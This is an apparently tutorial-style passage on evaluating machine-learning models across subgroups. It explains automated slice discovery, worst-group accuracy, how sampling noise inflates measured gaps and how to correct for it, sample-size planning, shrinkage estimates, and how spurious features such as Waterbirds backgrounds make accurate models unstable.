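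Testers can more easily identify what caused a difference in accuracy if they run the model on the same cases twice and alter only one thing, because the mix of cases can't explain the difference. Kale and Bajwa made two such changes to their X-rays. In the first test, they replaced each image with one from another patient for whom the correct answer was the opposite. In the second, they slightly changed the original image's rotation, brightness and compression. A model that uses the image properly should change its answer in the first test and keep it in the second. The share of answers that changed in the first test minus the share that changed in the second was 0.42 for MedGemma and 0.46 for Lingshu, but only 0.09 for HuatuoGPT-Vision and 0.08 for Qwen2.5-VL.

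Controlled changes, such as rotating an image slightly or rewording a language model's prompt, cover only what the tester thinks to alter. A new scanner may change an image in ways that a small rotation does not reproduce.

### Automatic searches for weak groups

When nobody knows which groups to check, a program can look for them. Slice Finder, which Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, introduced, does this for data in tables. It needs a loss for every case, which is a penalty for a wrong or unconfident answer, and works as follows:

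1. Take every slice that a single condition defines, such as "sex = male" or "education = doctorate". Compare its average loss with that of all the other cases.
2. Divide the difference by a typical standard deviation of the individual losses to get an effect size. Keep the slices whose effect size reaches a threshold set by the user.
3. Test these slices for statistical significance, starting with the largest, and report those that pass.
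4. Add one more condition to each slice that failed either check, skip any new slice that lies inside one already reported, and repeat. Stop when the program has found as many slices as the user asked for, or has none left to try.

Chung and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, using census data on about 30,000 people. At a threshold of 0.2, the search would pick out men (effect size 0.28), people with master's degrees (0.23) and people with doctorates (0.33), if these groups also passed the significance test. People with bachelor's degrees, at 0.17, would fall below the threshold, so the search would combine that condition with others. It would skip "bachelor's degree and male" because it would already have reported all men.

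A search like this can run hundreds of tests, and some slices will look weak by chance. With eight independent tests at the usual 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is already 34%. Slice Finder therefore keeps an error budget that tests use up and each discovery partly restores.

Images have no columns to combine, so *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) first converts each image into a list of numbers, using a network that gives images and their descriptions similar numbers. It then clusters the images by these numbers, their correct labels and the model's predictions, so that a cluster tends to contain similar images with the same kind of error. Finally, it looks for the phrase that best describes each cluster. The team tested Domino in 1,235 settings where they already knew of a weak group. Domino found the group in 36% of them, while earlier methods found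 it in at most 23%.

A more recent method, *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026), is built for classifiers that first predict concepts a person can understand, such as "dark skin", and then use them to predict the class. It finds the concepts that most influence the model's wrong answers, clusters the errors by those concepts, and uses the concepts to explain each cluster. It recovered known biases better than earlier methods, but it doesn't apply to models without such concepts. For language models, it is often unclear whether a text is "wrong", so *BehaviorBox* (2025) searches instead for the kinds of text on which two models differ.

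All clustering methods can find a weak group only if it is separate from the other examples in the representation they use. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered their pneumothorax classifier's internal features, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had chest drains, compared with 84% in the low-error one. The same technique failed on X-rays of bones and joints, where images with metal hardware were about equally common in both clusters (29% and 26%). Failing to find a weak group is therefore only slight evidence that none exists.

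### The worst subpopulation of a given size

Instead of naming groups in advance, one could ask how accurate a model is on the worst 10% of cases, whoever they are. But if any subset is allowed, the answer is trivial. Model A is wrong about 5.8% of patients, so its worst 10% consists of all those errors plus 4.2% of patients it got right, for an accuracy of 42%. Its worst 5% consists entirely of errors, for an accuracy of zero. In general, with error rate e and share α,

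accuracy on the worst share α = max(0, 1 − e/α)

This measure depends on the model only through its error rate, so it can never rank two models differently from average accuracy. It can add information only if the subset is defined by chosen attributes. In the last two columns of the next table, the selection can depend on a patient's hospital but not on whether the model's prediction for that patient was correct.

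| Share of patients | A, any subset | B, any subset | A, selected by hospital | B, selected by hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 0% | 69% | 90.6% |
| 10% | 42% | 26% | 72% | 90.8% |
| 20% | 71% | 63% | 82% | 91.4% |

Model A is at least as good as Model B in every row when any subset is allowed, but worse in every row when selection is by hospital. For the 10% row, the worst selection is everyone from Hospitals 3 and 4.

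Li and colleagues extend this to attributes with many values, including continuous ones such as age. Let μ(z) be the expected loss for cases with attributes z. The worst-case loss for share α is the average of μ over the fraction α of cases with the highest μ. We don't observe μ, because the data contain only one loss per patient, not the average for all patients with the same attributes.

Their method therefore splits the test data into several parts. For each part, it fits a regression on the other parts to predict the loss from the attributes. It then selects the cases with the highest predicted losses, averages those predictions, and corrects the average by the difference between the cases' actual and predicted losses. The regression determines which cases are selected, but their actual losses largely determine the result. The method can't simply pick out errors, because the regression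 is fitted without the outcomes in the part where cases are being selected. Under certain technical conditions, the correction also makes valid confidence intervals possible even when the regression is fairly inaccurate.

In one experiment, Li and colleagues compared four satellite-image models, all with about 60% accuracy on images from 2002 to 2013. DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss, but CLIP WiSE-FT did best on small worst-case subpopulations. On images from 2016 to 2018, CLIP WiSE-FT had 56% accuracy, compared with 51% to 53% for the others. On the images from Africa in that later period, it had 38% accuracy, compared with 31% to 33%. Choosing by the worst-case estimate would thus have selected the better model without using any later data, though this was only one choice among four models.

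The result depends heavily on which attributes are included. When Li and colleagues added the correct label to the satellite data's attributes, the worst-case losses rose sharply. Adding all the model's inputs as well would bring back the trivial case, where the worst subset is the examples the model gets wrong. The result also depends on the subset's share of the data, which a known group can help set. For warfarin, they suggest 5%, the share of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over.

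Sometimes the goal is to test one kind of change while holding everything else constant. A hospital may want to know how a model would cope if doctors ordered more blood tests for the same patients. The worst subset might be unhelpful if it differed from the full group mainly in age. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) presents a method that lets the user choose which variables may change and which must keep their original distribution. The method selects the same share of patients at every value of the fixed variables, choosing those whose changeable variables predict the highest loss.

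One evaluation of this method used a model that detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and varied test orders while holding demographics and disease status fixed. The model's home hospital ordered a particular test for 11% of patients, and a second hospital with similar patients ordered it for 23%. In the home hospital's data, the 39% of patients on whom the model did worst also had a 23% testing rate. The model's estimated accuracy on those patients was close to its actual accuracy at the second hospital, which fell within the estimate's 95% confidence interval. This is encouraging, but it is a single comparison, and a worst-case estimate is only a lower bound on actual accuracy.

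Li and colleagues argue that the proof behind this estimator contains errors and that its correction does not remove the bias as claimed. If they are right, the confidence interval is less trustworthy, but the definition of the subset is unaffected. Neither method can assess conditions missing from the data. As Subbaswamy and colleagues point out, records from an emergency department can't show how a model would perform in intensive care, because some events in intensive care never occur in an emergency department.

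### When a gap is not the model's fault

A model can do worse on one group because that group's cases are harder. Suppose two clinics see clear cases, of which 5% turn out to have a disease, and ambiguous cases, of which 60% do. If the available information can't separate the cases any further, the best possible classifier predicts no disease for the clear cases and disease for the ambiguous ones. It is right on 95% of the clear cases and 60% of the ambiguous ones. At Clinic X, where 80% of cases are clear, its accuracy is 88%. At Clinic Y, where only 40% are clear, it is 74%. No classifier using the same information could do better at either clinic, so the 14-point gap comes entirely from the mix of cases.

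*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* uses causal diagrams to identify when this happens, and proposes a weighted estimate to check for it. The evaluator reweights the whole test population to match one group's mix of cases, then compares the model's performance on the reweighted population with its performance on that group. In the example, the model is right 81% of the time over both clinics together and 74% of the time at Clinic Y. When the combined population is reweighted to Clinic Y's mix, its accuracy also becomes 74%.

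The evaluator can match the groups on different variables, and each choice doubles as a statistical test of independence. For a model that doesn't use group membership as an input, the readings are:

| Match the groups on | If the difference disappears, the data are consistent with |
|---|---|
| The model's inputs | The same inputs carrying the same chance of the outcome in every group |
| The correct label | Groups that differ only in how common the outcome is |
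| The model's score | A given score meaning the same risk in every group |

If a difference remains after matching on the inputs, group membership contains information about the outcome that the inputs don't, and adding it to the model could probably improve predictions. The paper applied this to US census data, grouping people by race and ethnicity. For public health insurance coverage, the inputs generally didn't explain the differences, and adding race and ethnicity to the model improved predictions for nearly every group. For income, the inputs explained more of the differences, and adding race and ethnicity helped less.

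Even when reweighting removes a difference in accuracy, a better model might have had a smaller difference to begin with. Suppose a worse model predicts "no" for everyone at the two clinics. It is right about only 40% of the ambiguous cases, so its accuracy is 84% at Clinic X and 62% at Clinic Y. Reweighting removes this 22-point gap too, although a better model would have avoided 8 points of it. The estimate shows only that the mix of cases produced the gap. The paper also warns that if the data are a biased sample of the population, both the group comparison and the tests can mislead unless we know how the bias arose.

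A model can perform worse for one group because it relies on a feature that is more common in one group than another. Earlier studies had found that pneumothorax classifiers worked better for one sex than the other, even when trained on equal numbers of men and women. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng et al., 2024) used an automatic search to find the clusters of X-rays on which classifiers performed best and worst, and these clusters differed in how many patients had chest drains. Among patients without a pneumothorax in one dataset, 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women had a drain. The sex difference in AUROC was significant in the original test data but not after the researchers equalised the share of patients with drains. A non-significant difference isn't necessarily zero, but the result suggests that the model's reliance on drains caused much of the gap, so a developer should try to fix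 that reliance first.

Poor labels can also create a gap between groups. If a model is right about 95% of cases in two groups, but a random 10% of one group's yes-or-no labels are wrong, its measured accuracy on that group falls to 86%. Label quality does vary between groups. In the bone and joint X-rays that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied, the original labels marked 92% of fractures as abnormal but only 60% of cases of degenerative joint disease. A classifier trained on those labels had an AUROC of 0.76 for degenerative disease and 0.91 overall, though degenerative disease is also harder to see.

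Testing against better labels can help distinguish these explanations. Kale and Bajwa's original labels came from written radiology reports, so they repeated the pneumothorax test on another dataset, in which radiologists had outlined each collapsed lung. Lingshu's detection rate rose from 67% to 86% and MedGemma's from 38% to 47%. Better labels may explain part of the rise, but the images also differed. HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL again detected none of the 432 cases, so poor labels can't explain their failure.

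## Why measured gaps are too large, and how to correct them

Suppose that a model is exactly 90% accurate on each of 20 groups, so its true max-min gap is zero. Someone who doesn't know this tests it on 100 cases from each group. Few groups will score exactly 90%, because the model will happen to get a few more or a few less right. The typical size of this error is the standard error:

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points

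On average, the best of the 20 groups will score about 95% and the worst about 84%, so the test will show a gap of about 11 points even though the groups don't differ.

Chance has such a large effect on the gap because the highest score comes from a lucky group and the lowest from an unlucky one. Good and bad luck mostly cancel out in an average over all the groups, but they add up in the gap. If the tester collected 100 new cases per group, the group that came last the first time would score 90% on average, and a different group would probably come last.

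Dividing the same 2,000 cases into more groups makes the false gap larger. Each group's score becomes noisier, and the highest and lowest scores are picked from a larger set.

| Groups | Cases per group | Standard error | Expected worst-group accuracy | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 400 | 1.5 points | 88% | 3.5 points |
| 20 | 100 | 3.0 points | 84% | 11 points |
| 100 | 20 | 6.7 points | 70% | 30 points |

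### How much the variance overstates the spread

Lum and colleagues found this problem in every measure of spread they collected. It affects the mean absolute deviation and the largest deviation because positive and negative errors no longer cancel once their signs are dropped. For the other measures except the variance, they simulated 5,000 people and split them evenly into between 5 and 150 groups. Every measure was too high on average, and the excess grew with the number of groups. A model could therefore seem to vary more between 40 languages than between 15 age bands even if the true variation were the same.

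The variance is the easiest measure to correct, because its average excess has a simple formula. Compute it by dividing by K − 1, as Lum and colleagues do, and write σ_g for the standard error of group g's accuracy. Then

expected observed variance = true variance + (σ₁² + … + σ_K²) / K

The last term is the mean sampling variance. Noise adds σ_g² to the expected square of each accuracy, so it adds the total of the σ_g² to the expected sum of squares. Measuring distances from the observed mean, which is also noisy, removes 1/K of that total. Dividing the remainder by K − 1 gives exactly the mean of the σ_g². In the 20-group example, the true variance is zero but the expected observed variance is 9 squared points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 3 points.

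The correction is to estimate this excess and subtract it:

corrected variance = observed variance − mean of a_g(1 − a_g)/n_g

If the result is negative, Lum and colleagues set it to zero. The statistician William Cochran introduced this estimator in 1954, and it later became popular for measuring how much results vary between studies.

In the four-hospital example, the correction matters for Model B but changes almost nothing for Model A. If the accuracies are measurements on 10,000 patients, Model A's observed variance is 295.6 squared points and its mean sampling variance is only 3.7. For Model B, the observed variance is 1.67 and the mean sampling variance is 1.50. The correction lowers B's standard deviation from 1.3 points to 0.4, so most of its apparent variation between hospitals could be chance. Three quarters of B's sampling variance comes from Hospital 4, which has only 200 patients.

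The correction works poorly for tiny groups. A model's accuracy on a group of one is either 0% or 100%, so the formula a_g(1 − a_g)/n_g gives a sampling variance of zero, even though the uncertainty is greatest for groups this small. Lum and colleagues found many single-person groups when they divided the Adult income dataset, a standard set of US census records, by race and ten-year age band.

### Why an ordinary bootstrap adds the noise twice

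An estimate of the variance also needs an interval to show how uncertain it is, and analysts often compute one with the bootstrap. They draw a new test set at random from the old one, allowing cases to repeat, and recompute the estimate. After doing this hundreds of times, they report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

This goes wrong for measures of spread. A group with a true accuracy of 90% might score 93% by luck, and its bootstrap samples will then vary around 93%. The luck in the original sample stays in every bootstrap sample, and the resampling adds about as much noise again. For a group with true accuracy p and n cases, the variance of a resampled accuracy is

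2p(1 − p)/n − p(1 − p)/n²

In the 20-group example, this comes to 17.9 squared points instead of 9. Subtracting the sampling variance once would leave about 9, so the bootstrap estimate of the standard deviation between groups would still be about 3 points, even though the groups are identical. Lum and colleagues' "double-corrected" estimator therefore subtracts the whole expression from the variance in each bootstrap sample, using the resampled accuracies in place of the unknown p.

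They tested all three versions on 5,000 simulated cases in 100 groups, with either 50 cases in each group or between 10 and 90. The groups' true accuracies were either all 80% or evenly spaced from 10% to 90%. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 simulations in which a 95% interval contained the true variance.

| Group sizes | True accuracies | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Double-corrected |
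|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Equal | Different | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal | Different | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

The zeros for the uncorrected version are expected. When all groups are equally accurate, the true variance is zero, but measured accuracies almost never agree exactly, so the uncorrected interval lies above zero. The third row is stronger evidence against the uncorrected interval. The true differences there are very large and the two layers of noise add only about 14% to the variance, yet the interval still missed the true value in most of the simulations.

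Lum and colleagues then trained a classifier on the Adult income data to predict who earned more than $50,000, and it was 87.3% accurate on the test set. One measure they compared was the true positive rate, the share of actual high earners that the model identified. The uncorrected intervals for its variance across racial groups and across age groups excluded zero, which seemed to show real differences, but the double-corrected intervals included zero. The smallest of the eight age groups made up only 0.1% of the test data, or about 15 people, so its true positive rate was very uncertain.

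No such simple formula exists for the max-min gap, because the amount by which it is too large depends on how the true accuracies are spread out. A tester can still simulate the gap that equally accurate groups of the same sizes would show, as in the 20-group example, and compare it with the measured gap. Some gaps are much too large to be due to chance. When Bissoto and colleagues used an automatic search to divide chest X-rays into 15 groups, their classifier's accuracy ranged from 61% to 92%. If each group had 500 images, chance alone would produce a gap of about 5 points. A search for weak groups can also exaggerate a gap by picking groups that scored low by chance, so the tester should measure accuracy again on cases the search didn't use.

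### Worst-group accuracy and the number of groups

Noise also biases worst-group accuracy, making it too low. In *Stylized Meta-Album*, Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) redrew photographs in different visual styles, such as "aurora" or "autumn leaves", and counted each combination of subject and style as a group. Eight subjects and eight styles gave 64 groups, and twelve of each gave 144. On their aircraft and texture images, worst-group accuracy fell to nearly zero as they added groups, even though overall accuracy stayed relatively high.

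Chance is only part of the explanation. The task also became harder because there were more subjects to tell apart, and a larger collection of groups is more likely to include one that is truly difficult. Mussard and colleagues also give a formula for the effect of chance. If the accuracies of G groups vary at random around the same mean with standard deviation σ, the expected minimum is about σ√(2 ln G) below the mean. The formula is accurate only for very large G. For 20 groups, it gives 2.4 standard deviations, but the correct value for normally distributed accuracies is 1.9.

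The lowest measured group accuracy is noisy, so it is also a poor guide for choosing training settings, such as the learning rate. Mussard and colleagues propose choosing the settings with the highest average accuracy over the three worst groups instead. They tested this on six image collections, using a method that trains on equal numbers of examples from each group. With 64 groups, their rule led to higher worst-group accuracy on the final test than choosing by worst-group accuracy did in five of the six collections. The gains ranged from 1.3 to 10.0 points, though the smallest are within the margin of error. With 16 groups, the rule helped in only three collections.

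With 64 groups, even choosing a model by overall accuracy worked better than choosing by worst-group accuracy in four of the six collections. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, which compared classes, choosing by worst-class accuracy had worked far better than choosing by overall accuracy. The number of groups and the number of validation cases in each may explain the difference.

Averaging the accuracies of the three worst groups reduces the noise but doesn't remove the bias. In the 20-group example, the average would be about 4.5 points below the true 90%, compared with 6 points for the worst group alone.

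### When small groups disappear

Leaving out or merging small groups is an easy way to reduce noise, but it can hide real failures. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) drew a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients. It contained 2,689 women, of whom 620 were over 80, and only six of those were Hispanic. Combining sex, age and ethnicity gave 32 groups. Eight had fewer than ten patients, and a minimum group size of 25 would have excluded nearly half of the 32 groups.

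*meval* (2025), a toolbox for comparing a model's performance across groups, lets the user set a minimum size below which it ignores a group. It also offers the Wilson interval, a better way to show the uncertainty. If a model were right about all six Hispanic women over 80, the usual formula would give a standard error of zero. The 95% Wilson interval would run from 61% to 100%, because six cases are too few for a precise estimate.

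Merging groups can also hide differences between them. An earlier analysis of a model that predicted COVID-19 risk put everyone who was neither white nor Black into a single category. *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (2023), by the same researchers, divided that category and found substantially different estimates for Asian patients and for Hispanic or Latino patients. The groups were small, so part of that difference may be noise, but the merged category would have hidden it either way.

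Giving small groups less weight can also make a large failure look small. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) criticises a rule that multiplies each group's distance from the average accuracy by its share of the cases. At Hospital 4, Model A is 34.2 points below its average, but the rule counts this as only 0.7 points because the hospital has 2% of the patients. At Hospital 1, where Model A does best, it is 3.8 points above its average, which the rule counts as 2.7. The rule also discourages developers from collecting more data on a small group, because a larger share would make the same failure count for more.

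A corrected variance of zero doesn't prove that the groups are equal either. If one of the 20 groups had a true accuracy of 80% and the rest stayed at 90%, the true variance would rise by only 5 squared points. With 100 cases per group, a standard test for any variation between the groups would miss this about half the time. Herlihy and colleagues detected no difference between groups in how often a model missed diabetes patients who were later readmitted, but they concluded that the groups were too small to tell whether the rates differed.

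The same caution applies to measures that count only statistically significant differences. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes the "significant excess", the distance from zero to the nearest end of the gap's confidence interval. If a group trails the others by 12 points with an interval from 3 to 21, its significant excess is 3 points. If the interval includes zero, the excess is zero. This prevents noise from looking like a gap, but a developer could also lower the excess by testing on fewer cases, which widens the interval.

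### How many cases a comparison needs

The most direct remedy is to test more cases from each group. To compare two groups with true accuracies p₁ and p₂, the number needed in each is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. For true accuracies of 90% and 85%, the formula gives about 683 cases per group.

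| True accuracies | Gap | Cases needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | 10 points | about 200 |
| 90% and 85% | 5 points | about 680 |
| 90% and 88% | 2 points | about 3,800 |
| 55% and 50% | 5 points | about 1,560 |

Comparisons between small groups can reliably detect only large drops. Kale and Bajwa's smallest groups, for example, had 72 X-rays each. Comparing two groups of that size could reliably detect only a drop from 90% to about 72% or lower.

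Extra cases from a larger group help only up to a point. Even with unlimited data on the group at 90%, the tester would need about 400 cases from the group at 85%. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) explains how to plan for unequal group sizes and for other measures, such as false positive rates.

Comparing many groups requires even more cases. Twenty groups form 190 pairs. Detecting the same 5-point gap while keeping the chance of any false alarm across all the pairs below 5% would take about 1,750 cases per group, or 35,000 in total. Reducing the expected false gap in the 20-group example from 11 points to 1 would take about 12,500 cases per group.

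More data also doesn't help if it is collected in a biased way. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, used 68,371 chatbot responses that users had rated. They made responses that users had rejected about twice as likely to be sampled as others, then analysed the samples as if they were random. As the samples grew, the bias stayed about the same but the intervals became narrower, so they contained the true value less often.

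### Borrowing information from other groups

When more data are unavailable, a multilevel model can estimate a small group's accuracy partly from the results of other groups. The simplest version pulls each measured accuracy towards the overall mean, which statisticians call shrinkage:

estimate = w × a_g + (1 − w) × m, where w = true variance / (true variance + σ_g²)

Suppose true accuracies vary between groups with a standard deviation of 3 points around a mean of 90%, and one group scores 80%. If its standard error is also 3 points, w is ½ and the estimate is 85%. If the group is smaller and has a standard error of 6 points, w is 0.2 and the estimate is 88%. In practice, the analyst also has to estimate the true variance, for example with the corrected variance.

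Shrinkage makes individual estimates more accurate on average. Herlihy and colleagues compared several versions on repeated samples of their diabetes data and found the greatest improvement over separate estimates for groups of 25 or fewer. Their own method also uses shared attributes, so an estimate for older Hispanic women can draw on results for other older patients. Its intervals were up to 20% narrower than the usual ones and still contained the true value about as often as intended. *Model-based metrics* (2021) earlier proposed a related method with even narrower intervals, but Herlihy and colleagues found that these missed the true value too often.

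The extra information may reduce error more than the shrinkage does. Kawano and colleagues estimated the accuracy of the language model phi-4 on 34 types of task from 932 questions, or about 27 per type. When they estimated each type separately, the typical error was 8.2 points. Shrinking the estimates towards a common mean barely reduced the error, but it fell to 5.9 points when they also used how often earlier models had answered each question correctly and which benchmark each type of task came from.

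Shrinkage can still hide a failure, because it also pulls a group that is truly much worse than the others towards the mean. The shrunken estimates also understate the spread between groups, so they should not be used to calculate it. In the example with w = ½, the true variance is 9 squared points. The measured accuracies would have a variance of about 18, but the shrunken ones would have a variance of only 4.5.

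### Intervals that hold for every group at once

Separate 95% intervals aren't enough to identify which groups a model fails, because with 20 independent groups there is a 64% chance that at least one interval misses the true accuracy. Simultaneous intervals are wide enough that all of them contain their group's true accuracy 95% of the time. In this example, that means widening each interval from about ±6 points to about ±9.

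In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) use a bootstrap to construct such bounds for large collections of overlapping groups. Their method can certify that a model works well enough for a group, or flag a group for which it may not. A wrong certificate does more harm than a wrong flag, so they require certificates to hold for all groups at once but only limit the expected share of wrong flags. They audited COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, on 58 groups defined by race, sex and age. They flagged groups whose false positive rate was at least 5 points above average, with at most 10% of the flags expected to be wrong.

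Small groups remain difficult. Cherian and Candès's simplest bound was too loose except for the largest groups, so they had to rescale it to get usable results for smaller ones. According to *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025), bootstrap intervals are unreliable when groups are extremely small.

When a group's accuracy is uncertain, whether to accept the model depends on who has the burden of proof. Himmelreich and colleagues describe an "optimist", who accepts a model unless the data show that some group falls below a minimum accuracy, and a "pessimist", who rejects it unless the data show that every group is above the minimum. Suppose the minimum is 88%. Model B's accuracy on 200 patients at Hospital 4 is 90%, and the interval they would use runs from 86.5% to 93.5%. Because this interval includes 88%, the optimist would accept B for this hospital and the pessimist would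 reject it. If B were still 90% accurate after about 600 patients, both would accept it. The pessimist's rule therefore gives a vendor with a good model a reason to collect more data.

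## How an accurate model becomes unstable

Some gaps in accuracy are too large to be noise, and neither harder cases nor poor labels explain them. Three problems in training can leave a model accurate on average but unreliable in some conditions. The model may rely on a spurious feature, which predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. The training data may contain too few examples of some groups. Or many models may fit the training data equally well, so which one the developer gets depends on chance.

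Suppose a classifier has to tell cows from camels in photographs, with equal numbers of each, using two features. The animal's shape, which is often partly hidden, indicates the right animal 85% of the time wherever the photograph comes from. The background (grass or sand) indicates the right animal 95% of the time in the training data, but not necessarily elsewhere, so it is a spurious feature. Assume the two features' errors are independent within each class.

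| | Share of training data | Accuracy using shape | Accuracy using background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual background | 95% | 85% | 100% |
| Unusual background | 5% | 85% | 0% |
| Average accuracy | | 85% | 95% |
| Max-min gap | | 0 points | 100 points |

Standard training minimises the average loss, so it favours the background. Combining background and shape wouldn't improve accuracy, because when they disagree the background is right 77% of the time. The most accurate classifier for this mix of photographs therefore ignores shape and gets every cow on sand wrong.

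A classifier that uses only the background is right when an animal appears on its usual background and wrong otherwise. It therefore becomes less accurate than the shape classifier once fewer than 85% of animals appear on their usual background, which happens if the background changes in 10% of cases. If only half the animals appeared on their usual background, the background classifier's accuracy would fall to 50%, while the shape classifier's would remain 85%.

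Adding another reliable feature would improve both accuracy and robustness. Suppose the classifier also has a third feature, such as coat texture, that is right 85% of the time on all backgrounds and errs independently of the other two. The best classifier is then a majority vote of the three, which raises average accuracy from 95% to 96.5% and accuracy on unusual backgrounds from 0% to 72%.

Real training data contain features like the background. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. If the doctors knew things that the image didn't show, the most accurate model on such data has to use the marks. But the marks would be missing in a clinic that uses the model to help make that judgement.

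Researchers use "spurious" to mean different things. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that isn't causal. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 65 papers and found that very few relied on this definition. Researchers more often object that a feature is irrelevant to the task, that it fails on new data, that a person wouldn't use it, or that using it could do harm. A correlation can be spurious in one of these senses but not another. For example, the moon's phase affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so moonlight could help to predict the tides without causing them. Moonlight would probably keep predicting the tides in new conditions, which is what matters for robustness.

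### Why models use a spurious feature they don't need

In the example, the model favored the background because shape was right only 85% of the time. In most photographs, an animal's shape identifies it with near certainty, so a model could ignore the background without losing accuracy, but neural networks often use it anyway.

One explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple patterns before complicated ones. A patch of green is easier to detect than the outline of a cow. If both predict the label well, the model may learn to rely on the green patch, leaving little training error to drive it to learn the outline.

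*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) showed that simplicity bias can't be the whole explanation. In its tasks, the reliable features predict the label perfectly, are as simple to use as the spurious feature, and are independent of it within each class. Models still used the spurious feature, for two reasons.

The first reason concerns the size of a model's weights. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and predicts the class from the sign of the total. The margin is this total multiplied by the correct label, coded as +1 or −1, so it is positive when the prediction is right. Many linear classifiers may fit the training data perfectly. Gradient descent, the usual method of reducing the loss in small steps, tends towards the one with the smallest weights that give every training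 example a margin of at least 1.

Nagarajan and colleagues observed that fitting more examples requires larger weights, perhaps because a larger sample includes more unusual cases. A model that uses only shape needs large weights to fit every cow and camel. If it also puts some weight on the background, the background helps it classify the many animals in their usual surroundings, and it can use shape to fit the few exceptions. This requires smaller weights overall, so training produces a model that uses both.

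They also proved how strong the effect must be. Let r be the size of the weights needed to fit only the exceptions by shape, divided by the size needed to fit all the examples by shape. If the background is coded as +1 or −1, its weight w satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1

When exceptions are rare, r is small and w must be large. If r is 0.04, w is at least 0.6. Moving a cow from grass to sand then lowers its margin by 2w, which is at least 1.2. A cow with a margin of 1 on grass would have a margin of −0.2 or less on sand, and the classifier would label it a camel. When the exceptions are as hard to fit as the whole dataset, r is close to 1 and w must be close to zero.

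The second reason is that training stops too early. Suppose that shape always matches the label and the background matches it 95% of the time, with both coded as +1 or −1. At the start, every example has the same loss, so the first step moves each weight in proportion to how well its feature agrees with the label on average. This average is 1 for shape and 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 for the background. After that step, the model classifies cows on both grass and sand correctly, but the margin is proportional to 1.9 for a cow on grass and only 0.1 for a cow on sand.

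Further training reduces the background's relative weight, but the training steps shrink as the loss falls. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the background's contribution to the prediction, relative to shape's, falls only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time. Halving it requires squaring the training time, for example from 1,000 units to 1,000,000.

One experiment tested this second effect separately, using two copies of a set of images, one with a spurious feature that agreed with the label and one with a spurious feature that disagreed. The first copy was then duplicated until it was ten times as large as the second. Duplicates don't change the weights needed to fit the data, so they could affect only the early steps of training. Neural networks trained on the unbalanced data were less robust to changes in the spurious feature than networks trained on balanced data,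 on both handwritten digits and small colour photographs.

Linear models on these simple tasks rely on the spurious feature only because of these two effects. Networks trained on real photographs can fail in less obvious ways. In another experiment, the team tinted most pictures of cats and dogs blue and the rest green, with no correlation between tint and animal. When every test picture was green, a network's accuracy still fell by about 20% or more. Checking which visible attributes correlate with the label would not have revealed this problem.

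### Waterbirds

The standard test for reliance on backgrounds is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built from two existing photograph collections. They cut birds out of their original pictures and pasted them onto new backgrounds, either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training data, 95% of each kind appear on their usual background. *ExMap* (2024), a paper on reducing reliance on spurious features, gives the size of each group:

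| Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |

In the test set, half of each kind of bird appears on each background, which provides enough unusual cases to measure. Sagawa and her team calculate average accuracy by weighting the accuracy on each of the four bird-and-background groups by that group's share of the training set. Their standard-trained ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, got every training image right. On the test set, its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst group was 60.0%.

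For large networks on this dataset, the worst group is waterbirds on land. If that was also true here, the identity for average accuracy bounds the model's accuracy on the other groups. Errors on waterbirds on land account for about 0.5 of the 2.7 percentage points of average error. The model was at least 60% accurate on landbirds on water, so errors on that group account for at most another 1.5 points. Its accuracy on the two large groups together must then have been between about 97.6% and 99.3%.

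The network clearly used the birds as well as the backgrounds, since the background alone would have given 95% accuracy on average and 0% on both small groups. How much it uses each depends on the details of training. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports 98.1% accuracy on average and 70.7% on the worst group, also with standard training. The average was 88.1% with the four groups weighted equally.

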